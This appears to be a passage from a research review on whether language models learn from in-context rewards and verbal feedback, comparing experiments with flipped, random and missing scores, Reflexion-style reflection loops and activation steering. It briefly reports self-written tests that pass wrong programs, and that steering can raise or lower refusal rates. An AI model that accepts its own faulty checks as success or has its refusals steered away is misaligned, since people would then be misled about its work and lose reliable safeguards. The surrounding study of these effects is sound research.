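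The statistics support a small effect better than no effect. On MBPP+, performance was 0.028 higher with true scores than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098). On HumanEval+, it was 0.037 higher with true scores than with missing ones (interval −0.056 to 0.130), so the data do not rule out a benefit of 13 percentage points. None of the six published comparisons found a reliable difference, but they did not include flipped scores, which should reduce a learner's performance most.

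The form of the feedback made some difference. When the researchers replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", flipping these grades did lower performance, so the model may have had some trouble interpreting the numbers. ScienceWorld totals can be negative, and a model that hasn't learned the scale may be unable to determine whether −40 is a good result.

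Kwon and colleagues also corrupted the attempts by mixing lines from two earlier programs into new ones, most of which did not run. With ten of these in the prompt, the model averaged 0.251 on MBPP+, compared with 0.245 for ten real attempts from its own history. Ten attempts at a different problem gave only 0.122. The researchers conclude that an attempt helps through its form and its relevance to the task, and need not be correct. But the mixing left useful lines in place, and these can still help even if the program is broken. On ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as the model's own history (−43.0 and −42.2), so the evidence that relevance matters comes mainly from the programming problems.

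### Repeating old answers

The model tends to copy the attempts in its prompt, even when they all score zero. Kwon and colleagues measured how often it wrote a program with the same structure as one of the ten it was shown. Without seeing the ten attempts, it reproduced one of them 16.3% of the time, because it tends to write similar programs. Showing the attempts without scores raised this to 34.3%. The rate was still about 27% when every score was set to zero, and about 30% when the model was explicitly told not to imitate repeated failures. Gumaan's small models behaved similarly when a failed tool call and its error message stayed in the context.

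The researchers also followed the worst and the best attempt in each record separately.

| What the prompt contained | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |
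| True scores, with five extra copies of this attempt | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| True scores, with a short written thought before the answer | 1.3% | 5.7% |

With true scores, the model repeated the best attempt more often and the worst one less often, and flipping the scores reversed both changes. This is what we would expect if the model were learning from the scores. But with 500 answers per condition, 3.0% is only about 15 repeats and 1.8% about nine, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

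As a more sensitive measure, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to an attempt with and without that attempt in the prompt. Including the worst attempt, without a score, raised its log probability by 0.416 per token, making each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a score changed this increase by at most 0.058, or about 14%.

The 14% compares a flipped score with no score. The measured value was 0.360 with the true low score and 0.474 with the false high one, a difference of 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The score also had relatively more influence on how often the model repeated the best attempt. Showing that attempt raised the repeat rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true score raised it by another 1.2. The score was still a weak influence on this model, but the 14% somewhat understates it.

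Moving an attempt to the end had the largest effect apart from extra copies. For the best attempt, it raised the repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix), which Kwon and colleagues take as evidence that position matters more than reward. But the same move hardly increased repeats of the worst attempt, and even five extra copies had little effect. A model that copied whatever came last would have repeated good and bad attempts alike, so either the score or the model's own judgment of the code led it to prefer the better program. Moving the best attempt to the end with a false score would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper includes no such run.

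With the written thought, the model repeated the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst, whereas with true scores alone the two rates were nearly equal. A little reasoning may therefore help a model act on the scores, or recognise good code by reading it.

### What 14 out of 360 can show

The paper's broadest test covered six models and 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Three of the models were small open ones, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3-4B. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could reason before answering. Every version of a prompt contained the same five earlier attempts, and only the scores differed.

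Kwon and colleagues counted a pair as reward-sensitive if true scores led to better performance than random scores, flipped scores and no record at all. Only 14 of the 360 pairs (3.9%) met this standard. But in 213 pairs, the record with true scores brought no improvement over answering without it, so there was no improvement to explain. Among the 147 pairs that did improve, 9.5% were reward-sensitive.

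Even that share is hard to interpret, because ties counted against reward. If the scores had no effect and no two results were ever equal, true scores would beat both random and flipped ones by chance in at least a third of the improved pairs, or about 49. They did so in only 14. So either true scores made the answers worse, which is unlikely given the other results, or ties were very common. Each result averages 15 answers to a short problem, and a capable model often passes every test whichever version of the scores it sees. Such a tie doesn't show whether the model would use the scores on a problem it found harder.

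The three reasoning models accounted for 108 of the 147 improved pairs and 8 of the 14 reward-sensitive ones. They benefited from the record far more often than the smaller models, and probably also reached the maximum score more often.

The researchers applied the same categories to the longer runs, in which a separate history of attempts built up under each version of the scores. On MBPP+, about half of the tasks that improved were reward-sensitive, a much larger share than in the test with fixed records, although chance alone could account for a good part of it. Rewards may also matter more over many rounds, because a small preference for better attempts affects what goes into later prompts.

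### False labels and false rewards

Kwon and colleagues compare their result to an earlier finding about ordinary in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues found that solved examples with randomly chosen labels helped models almost as much as correctly labeled ones. The form of the examples and the kind of text they contained seemed to matter more than whether the labels were correct. On this view, models largely ignore rewards in the same way they largely ignore labels.

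Later work complicated that picture. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that large models follow consistently flipped labels, even when the labels contradict what the models learnt in pretraining, while small models tend to keep to their prior knowledge. Unlike random labels, consistently flipped labels give the model a new rule to learn. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) also reports that models given systematically swapped labels rely more on what they already know than on the new input-label pairs.

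But smaller models do not always ignore false labels. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion weights, on examples in which every correct label was swapped for a wrong one by the same rule. GPT-J's accuracy fell, and it chose the swapped label increasingly often as it saw more examples, reaching twice the starting rate after 40.

The comparison between labels and rewards is also imperfect. A model that copies false labels gives wrong answers, because a label is the kind of answer it has to produce. A reward only rates an answer, so a model that copies earlier attempts can ignore a false reward and still write a good program if some of those attempts were good.

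The results on size suggest that Kwon and colleagues' findings may not hold for larger models. If larger models are better at following labels that contradict what they learned in pretraining, they may also be better at following rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with at most 9 billion weights and report no model above 100 billion, though OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of the other models in the study.

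### Why the two papers disagree

Song and colleagues conclude that language models learn from reward in context, while Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learn from the attempts. Their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld, mathematics, abstracts | Short programs, ScienceWorld |
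| Scores | Often one for each step | One for each attempt |
| Instructions | Explore, or aim for a higher reward | For programs, only to solve the task again |
| Main measure | Often the best result so far | Average result in each round |
| Controls | Zero scores, no scores, short memory | Flipped, random and missing scores |

ScienceWorld is the only task the two experiments share, and their prompts for it differed. Song and colleagues printed the reward for every action. In one of their examples, focusing on the water earned 66 points and most other actions earned nothing, so the model could see exactly which action to keep. Kwon and colleagues gave a single total for each game, so the model had to infer which of many actions had produced it. This difference alone might explain why rewards seemed to matter in one experiment and not in the other.

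A program is also easier to judge by reading than most of Song's answers. A model that understands the problem can often see which of ten attempts is sound, so a score adds little, whether true or false. In the abstracts test, the model could not judge its attempts this way because it had never seen the text it was trying to match. Rewards should matter most in that situation, and they appeared to do so.

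The instructions are a less likely explanation. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues told the model to avoid what had earned low returns and imitate what had earned high ones, and false scores still made little difference. But their model had to respond with only an action, whereas GPT-4.1 could write out its steps in the Game of 24 and a plan in the writing task, which gave it a chance to use the scores.

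Researchers can test whether a method works better with scores by removing them, and whether the model uses their content by flipping them. If Song's loop kept most of its advantage with flipped scores, the scores would have been helping in some way other than informing the model about its attempts. The clearest way to settle the disagreement would be to run GPT-4.1 on the abstracts with true, flipped and random scores, but nobody has reported that experiment.

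### Rewards in Frogger

Whether a model can use rewards at all may depend on reasoning. In *Frog Soup* (Li, Hao and Fulop, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini played the Atari game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. The prompt gave the positions of the cars and logs as text. Each step forward earned one point. The researchers either showed or hid the reward for past actions, and set reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

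At low effort, showing the reward for the latest action lowered the score. The model tended to repeat risky moves because they had just earned a point. At high effort, the same information raised the score from 22 to 45. When the prompt also included the three previous steps, showing rewards raised the score from 15 to 35.

These differences are large, but each figure seems to come from a single game with five lives, so a doubling is weak evidence. Scores also varied greatly between settings when rewards were hidden. With three past steps, for example, o3-mini scored 13 at low effort, 29 at medium and 15 at high.

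The best result also came with almost no history to learn from, since the prompt contained only the latest action and its reward. The model may simply have worked out what the game was about from getting a point for moving up. When the prompt included every past step, so that the model could compare actions over time, showing rewards slightly lowered the score. At low effort, then, the model did something like copying rewarded moves, and at high effort it may have used the reward as a hint about the goal, but neither requires building up an estimate from many results.

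### Swapped scores and the strongest models

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested false feedback on a task where models have a lot of prior knowledge. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 of more than 18,000 genes to switch off, trying to find those with a strong effect on the cell. The researchers then gave it either the real results or results randomly reassigned among the genes. In a data set on the immune protein IL-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 such genes with real results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B showed no consistent benefit from real results either.

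The models seem to have chosen genes using what they already knew about them. Standard statistical methods usually found more when given the two small models' numerical representations of the genes, so those representations contained information that the models did not use in context. The task is also much harder than sorting bank messages, because a result for one gene helps only if the model can guess which other genes behave similarly.

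A stronger model gave a very different result on a simpler choice. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 24 scored records of past choices among four data-collection methods, and ran the model at its highest reasoning effort. They either swapped scores between methods or moved whole records to new positions. After allowing for random variation between repeated answers, swapping the scores changed about 81% of the model's decisions, while moving the records changed none.

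The researchers built the records so that several simple rules would give different answers. The model always chose the action with the highest average score, with both the original and the swapped scores. Its choice matched the most frequent action in only 18% to 28% of cases and the most recent action in 20% to 23%, so copying cannot explain these choices. Replacing the action names with meaningless labels made no difference, so the names cannot explain them either.

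The contrast between Kwon's models and GPT-6 Astra is partly due to the task, because Kwon's models had to write a program, whereas GPT-6 Astra only had to pick from a list on which the scores were the main guide. Xu and colleagues also tested the small model Qwen3-8B with a similar list. Swapping the scores changed 25% of its choices, and moving the records changed 15%. Even a small model can therefore be sensitive to reward in such a task, but its choices also depend on the order of the records.

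Trusting false scores hurt GPT-6 Astra's results on a longer task. The model received eight past results for different ways of building a statistical model, ran three new experiments and then submitted a final choice. With true past scores, its choices earned 0.618 on a hidden test, barely above the 0.610 earned by a program that picked its experiments at random. With swapped scores, its choices earned 0.359, while the random program's earned 0.443. The false scores changed which experiments the model ran as well as its final choice, and the three true results from those experiments were not enough to offset them.

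That failure is good evidence that the model used the past scores to decide what to do, since a model that did not use them would not have lost so much. It does not show whether the model detected that its new results disagreed with the old ones, as a prediction error would require.

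## Written critiques, test results and self-written lessons

The scaffolds around practical agents usually return error messages, failed tests and written lessons as well as a score. Researchers use the term "verbal reinforcement learning" for improvement from such text. The text combines a judgement of the attempt with facts about the task, and the two can have separate effects.

### "Returned 3, expected 4"

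Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that counts the pages in a reading assignment, given the first and last page numbers. Its function subtracts the first number from the last. The scaffold runs a test with pages 3 to 6 and puts the result in the context: "Failed: returned 3, expected 4".

The word "failed" is the evaluation, which is a reward in the sense used here and would be the same for any wrong program. The numbers are information, mostly because of "expected 4", since the agent could have worked out "returned 3" from its own code. The expected value implies that both end pages count, so the agent adds 1, which corrects the function.

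The agent can make this repair without expecting a reward. It would make the same change if nobody had run a test and a colleague had mentioned that pages 3 to 6 should give 4. If it were told only "failed", it would have to search through possible mistakes, and expecting the old version to fail again would help. An experimenter can therefore test for learning from reward by changing the evaluation while keeping the information the same, or by removing the information while keeping the evaluation.

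*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes judging whether a solution is right from giving usable help. It reports that a system with weak judgement but good critiques can outperform one with better judgement and no critiques. An agent can therefore improve a good deal from feedback that is unreliable about whether its solution is right.

### How Reflexion works

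*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "verbal reinforcement learning". Its loop has three roles, and one language model can fill all of them with different prompts. The actor attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt using an answer key, a hand-written rule, a model's judgment or tests that the model wrote itself. If the attempt fails, the third role uses the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons to write a short reflection on what went wrong.

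The scaffold then stores the reflection, resets the task and puts the stored reflections into the actor's next prompt. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, so older ones drop out. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out.

In one published run, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, which also has a lamp. It picks up the mug, walks to desk 2, tries twice to use the lamp there and fails. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp.

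The diagnosis is doubtful. The agent failed because it had walked away from the lamp, and on the successful attempt it again took the mug first. The failure prompted the reflection, but the reflection probably helped by recording the lamp's location, which the agent had seen during the first attempt and could have noted even if that attempt had succeeded.

### Reflexion's gains in 2023

Shinn and colleagues reported large improvements with the models of the time. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than the same agent retrying without reflections. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the gain was 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%.

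On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. GPT-4's self-written tests were less reliable there. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop ends when a program passes, even if it is wrong. Reflections did not improve the HumanEval score of StarChat-beta, an open model. They also did not clearly help on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts.

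They also removed parts of the loop on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full loop. With test results but no written reflection it stayed at 60%, and with reflections but no tests it fell to 52%, because it could not identify the programs that were already correct and broke some of them. These differences are small, since eight points is four problems. In a similar experiment on HotPotQA, adding a reflection raised the score 8 points above only showing the model its latest attempt.

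The Rust result suggests that GPT-4 in 2023 could not make much use of an error message until it had put the lesson into words. That supports the value of writing, but it leaves open whether the improvement came from the failure mark or the explanation. Later comparisons, including the one in which numerical scores beat Reflexion on the Game of 24, also raised the question of how much of the improvement came from having more tries.

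### Criticism without an outside score

In *Self-Refine* (2023), the same model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, over several rounds. The method needs no test or answer key. The feedback may include numerical scores, but the model assigns them itself, so it receives no external reward.

The content of the critique made some difference. When asked to make programs faster, the model scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 when it revised without feedback. When asked to invent acronyms, its score fell from 56.4 to 48.0 without actionable feedback.

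In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their reasoning this way. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

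| Model and questions | First answer | With the answer key | Without the key, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key helps mainly by preventing the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments relied on such a key between attempts. Even with the key, reflection may contribute little to the gains. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that picked randomly among the untried options would correct half of the wrong answers in two more tries. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach about 88%, close to the model's own 89.7%. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, it would reach 91%, well above GPT-4's own 85.5%.

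Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's critiques had supplied instructions missing from the first prompt, much as "expected 4" supplied missing information in the page-counting test. When they reran the original prompts on a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

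The experiment used only models that predate reasoning models, including GPT-4 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so it does not show that current models cannot check their own work.

### More tries instead of more advice

A fair test of critiques compares them with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues did this for debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2%. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repairing faulty programs with writing new ones, using the same number of samples for each. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repair was not always better, and it compared least well when few samples were allowed.

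Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated evaluation from information more directly. GPT-4 had up to 15 tries at each of 100 problems per task. After each wrong answer, a reliable checking program returned either only a statement that the answer was wrong or a description of the first error. In the last two columns of the table, GPT-4 received only the original question on each try, and the checker accepted any correct answer.

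| Task | One try | GPT-4 criticises itself | "Wrong" only | First error described | 15 fresh tries | 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

On graph colouring, where the model must give connected points different colours, new attempts without feedback did as well as attempts with any kind of feedback. Results were much worse when GPT-4 criticised its own answers, because it rejected 96% of correct colourings. Reward still affects the results in these comparisons, but only because the checking program uses it to decide when to stop.

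Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, is a clear exception. Describing the first mistake raised success from 60% to 87%, well above the rate for 25 fresh tries. The information in the feedback must have helped, since telling the model only that its plan was wrong did worse than fresh tries. In the Game of 24, even the word "wrong" and a record of past attempts did better than 15 fresh tries, perhaps because the record helped GPT-4 avoid repeating expressions. But 25 fresh tries did better still, and Stechly and colleagues note that they cost less because the prompt does not grow.

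Removing a critique also makes revisions worse when the critique defines what a good answer is. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise an answer with or without a user's complaint about it. On naturalistic data, the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The evaluation checked whether the new answer dealt with that complaint, so a model that had not seen it had to guess what the user wanted. This is strong evidence that models use the information in a complaint, but the study did not test whether disapproval alone would have helped.

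### Correct feedback that models do not use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models the best possible feedback. A model had up to ten further tries at each question. After each mistake, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and often the full solution, and a filter hid the final answer in the critique. The prompt for each new try contained all the earlier answers and critiques. The models tested were three instruction-tuned Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with and without extended reasoning.

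Good critiques helped Llama 4 Maverick a lot. With them, it scored 73.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, 26.7 points (eight problems out of 30) higher than when the only feedback was that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 96.5% with critiques and 85.9% without.

But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers had o4-mini sort Claude's remaining errors, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels. Depending on the task, 63% to 100% of those errors came after Claude had failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Extended reasoning did not remove the problem.

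The models' behaviour on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of how they respond to reward. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would get any four-option question right by the fourth try. Even with corrective feedback, the models often kept returning to one or two options across many rounds. Performance improved when a program drew 25 answers, removed those that had already failed and picked from the rest. A model that expected rejected answers to fail again, and acted on that, would not have needed the program.

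Jiang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' confidence, the familiarity of the subject and the length of the reasoning required, but found no consistent relation. They did not test whether the models were copying their earlier wrong answers, all of which stayed in the prompt. Gumaan's results with small models suggest that copying could matter. In one comparison, the same faulty tool call was followed by either an error message or a false success message. A model that learns from feedback should be less likely to repeat the call after the error message. Three of the six models were reliably more likely to repeat it, two showed no clear difference, and only the smallest was less likely to. The error message may have encouraged repetition by naming the tool and its arguments again.

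When the same kind of model had to repair a program, a real error report made it slightly less likely to reproduce the faulty version. In the most extreme case, having the faulty program in the context had an effect 106 times as large in the opposite direction. Deleting the failed call altogether made repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable answer makes the same mistake when it gets the same prompt again. A short description of the failure did reduce repeats, and a Reflexion lesson resembles such a description.

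*SRPO* (2026), a method that uses reflections during training, includes a fuller set of controls. These include giving each problem a reflection written for another one, shuffling the reflection's words or sentences, using one fixed reflection for every problem, and reducing the reflection to whether the last attempt was correct. Applying all of these controls to agents with fixed weights would show how much the agents gain from the evaluation, from relevant advice and from just having more text in the context.

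### Verbal feedback in 2026

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that grew out of this work. Methods that don't change the model's weights include self-criticism, criticism based on tool output, debate, memories of past attempts and searches through alternative lines of reasoning. A typical coding agent changes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Tayal and colleagues point out that the agent may receive an accurate error message and still attribute the error to the wrong part of the code, and that a bad lesson stored in memory can lead to the same mistake in later attempts.

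Researchers now use the basic Reflexion loop mostly as a baseline. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) runs it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the first attempt fails, a separate call to the same model writes a reflection of at most five sentences for the second attempt. If that call returns nothing, the second attempt is a plain retry, which is the control condition that a test of reflection needs.

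*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses plain retry as its main comparison. Three lightweight models had six attempts at each task, drawn from WebShop and from MiniWoB, which involves operating small web pages. All methods shared the same first attempt and differed only in how they handled its failure. Besides Reflexion, the researchers adapted two newer methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which maintain a sheet or playbook of lessons. They also built their own method, VEX², in which a model lists possible plans after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

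| Method | MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, adapted | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE, adapted | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
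| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Reflexion helped GPT-5.4 nano by 16 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25) in the shop, the same kind of task where Reflexion had failed in 2023. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, it did slightly worse than plain retry in both settings. Only VEX² scored above retry in all six combinations of model and setting, and its two gains with GLM could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts but did not equalize the number of model calls, so the methods with written lessons also used more computation.

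Other current agents do very well with test feedback. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a coding agent set up engineering simulations, received the errors from running them and could make a limited number of repairs. It succeeded in 106 of 110 cases. Telling it to reflect on the files before running the simulation did not change that number, probably because modern coding models already check their work unprompted. However, with only four failures, there was little room to improve.

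In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) measured the effect of a detailed failure report. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles in a single attempt. A scaffold that had the model describe patterns, then write and test a program, raised this to 57.5%.

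When a program failed in this scaffold, the model received the input, the expected grid and the grid the program had produced. Removing the revisions based on these reports lowered the score by only 0.75 points. A version that let the model look for new patterns when its idea kept failing solved 67.25%. Failure was therefore more useful as a reason to abandon an idea than as a guide to fixing it. This resembles lose-shift, although the new search also began with a summary of what had gone wrong.

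### Hiding the lessons

Bai and colleagues also tested whether a model benefits from reading its own reflections on failed attempts. GPT-4o-mini had five attempts at each of 100 HotPotQA questions and six at each of the 134 AlfWorld tasks. In three conditions, the model wrote a reflection after each failure, but before the next attempt the scaffold hid all stored reflections with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The researchers compared these runs with runs that always showed the reflections and runs without any.

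On HotPotQA, the agent solved 49% of the questions with the lessons always visible and 50% without them. The interval for the difference runs from 5 points worse with the lessons to 3 points better. On AlfWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks with the lessons always visible, 74.6% without them, and 81.3% when the scaffold hid them a quarter of the time. With the lessons always visible, it solved 15 AlfWorld tasks that it failed without them, and failed 13 that it solved without them.

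Retrying without reflections worked much better here than in the original work. Shinn and colleagues reported that their agents without reflections never solved a HotPotQA question they had failed at first, even with some randomness in the answers. GPT-4o-mini without reflections solved 14 of the 64 questions it had failed at first. Some of Reflexion's original advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with an unusually weak baseline.

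The lessons did change the agent's behavior. In the intermediate conditions, it exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in 10.9% of later AlfWorld attempts when it could see the lessons, and in 37.6% when it could not. On HotPotQA the figures were 4.9% and 20.0%. But across all the conditions, changed sequences succeeded only about 19% of the time on AlfWorld and 6% on HotPotQA.

### What the word "reinforcement" means here

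Reinforcement, in the older psychological sense, strengthens the response that came before it. Reflexion does not do this. A success ends the loop, so it never affects a later attempt, and a failure leads to a written reflection. Shinn and colleagues compare the reflection to a gradient, which training algorithms use to adjust weights, because it gives the agent a direction in which to improve. Stechly and colleagues object that, in their tasks, most of the improvement remained after they removed any such direction.

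*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a stronger claim to be called learning than Reflexion. As in Reflexion, the model makes an attempt, writes a reflection and tries again, but this happens during training. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, and an algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's weights. Training then teaches the model to produce the successful second attempts from the task alone, so the improved behaviour survives without the reflection, whereas a Reflexion agent that loses its lessons goes back to plain retrying. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the method raised Qwen3-4B's final score to 0.87, compared with 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

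Tayal and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any method in which verbal feedback shapes an agent's outputs, its training or the definition of its task. Their survey is useful, but this definition covers even a task description that the model reads before it has done anything, so "reinforcement" no longer distinguishes between following instructions and learning from reward.

"Reinforcement" is a fair description of Reflexion's loop, since attempts lead to evaluations and evaluations lead to different attempts. But the loop alone doesn't show that the model itself learns from reward. Reflexion would support that claim if changing only the verdict on an attempt, while keeping every fact about the task the same, changed the next attempt in the right direction. Most of the improvements reported for verbal feedback come from experiments that did not test this.

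### Can a written lesson be an expectancy?

A lesson may include a prediction, such as "searching the drawers again will fail". This prediction is about a particular action, as a reward expectancy must be. It also comes from feedback if the model would have written something else after a success. Running Reflexion as normal can't confirm that, because it asks for reflections only after failures. A general warning that would fit any failed attempt is not a reward expectancy.

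The drop in repeated actions suggests that such sentences guide later choices. But "do not search the drawers again" might have the same effect without containing any estimate of reward. To test whether the model uses a sentence as a reward estimate, an experimenter could write that an action usually earns 4 points and vary the number listed for the alternative. A model using the estimate would choose the action when the alternative was listed at 2 points and avoid it when the alternative was listed at 6. A model following a ban would avoid the action both times.

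Even then, the model might only be taking advice. In *Feedback Friction*, a different model wrote the critiques, and a person could write a Reflexion lesson. The actor could then act on an estimate it had not formed from reward. The case for an expectancy is stronger if the same model writes the lesson and later acts on it, but the scaffold still has to carry the estimate from one attempt to the next.

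The comparison between the forecast and the result is again the hardest part to find. Reflexion makes it possible, because the model that writes each new reflection receives the stored lessons together with the latest trajectory and score. It could detect that a forecast was wrong, but the method doesn't require it to check for this. A forecast of failure may also never be tested, since an agent that relies on it will avoid the action. Occasionally hiding the lessons gives the agent a chance to try the action.

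VEX² comes closer to writing down values for different options. In one example, after a failed purchase of make-up, the model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to finding a different product, two to checking the current product's options and none to repeating the purchase. This plan ranks courses of action based on what happened and guides the next attempt. But the input for each new plan contains only the task, its rules, the record of failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It omits the earlier plan, so the model revises its priorities without access to its earlier expectations.

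## Measurements inside the network

A model that answers immediately may form expectations that it never writes down. These would exist only as numbers inside the network while it processes the text. With open models, researchers can record these numbers, look for quantities such as an expected value or a prediction error, and change them to see whether the model's choices change too.

### Reading activations and changing them

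For each token in the context, a transformer computes a list of numbers called activations. The list passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In Llama 3 70B, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token and passes through 80 blocks. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the text, so anything the model has learned from a record of rewards in the context must be somewhere in them.

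A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a quantity, such as arm B's average reward so far, in the network's activations. A researcher records the activations at many points, labels each point with the quantity's value, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum comes close to the label. If the sum also predicts the label in records not used in the fit, the researcher can decode the quantity from the activations.

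A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of features and then rebuilds the original list from them. Its training minimises:

squared rebuilding error + β × (sum of feature activity)²

The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active at any point. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. The researcher then checks whether any feature rises and falls with the quantity of interest.

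Decoding a quantity does not show that the model uses it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its label. In the earlier example of eight pulls, prediction error has a correlation of 0.94 with the reward, so a feature that registered only whether the last pull had won would look like an excellent measure of prediction error. The quantity may also be a by-product, in which case removing it would not change the model's behavior.

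To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change its activations. They can set the feature to zero, which they call a lesion by analogy with brain damage, or add a chosen direction to the activations, which they call steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common way of choosing the direction. The researcher averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding or subtracting this difference can make a model refuse more or less often.

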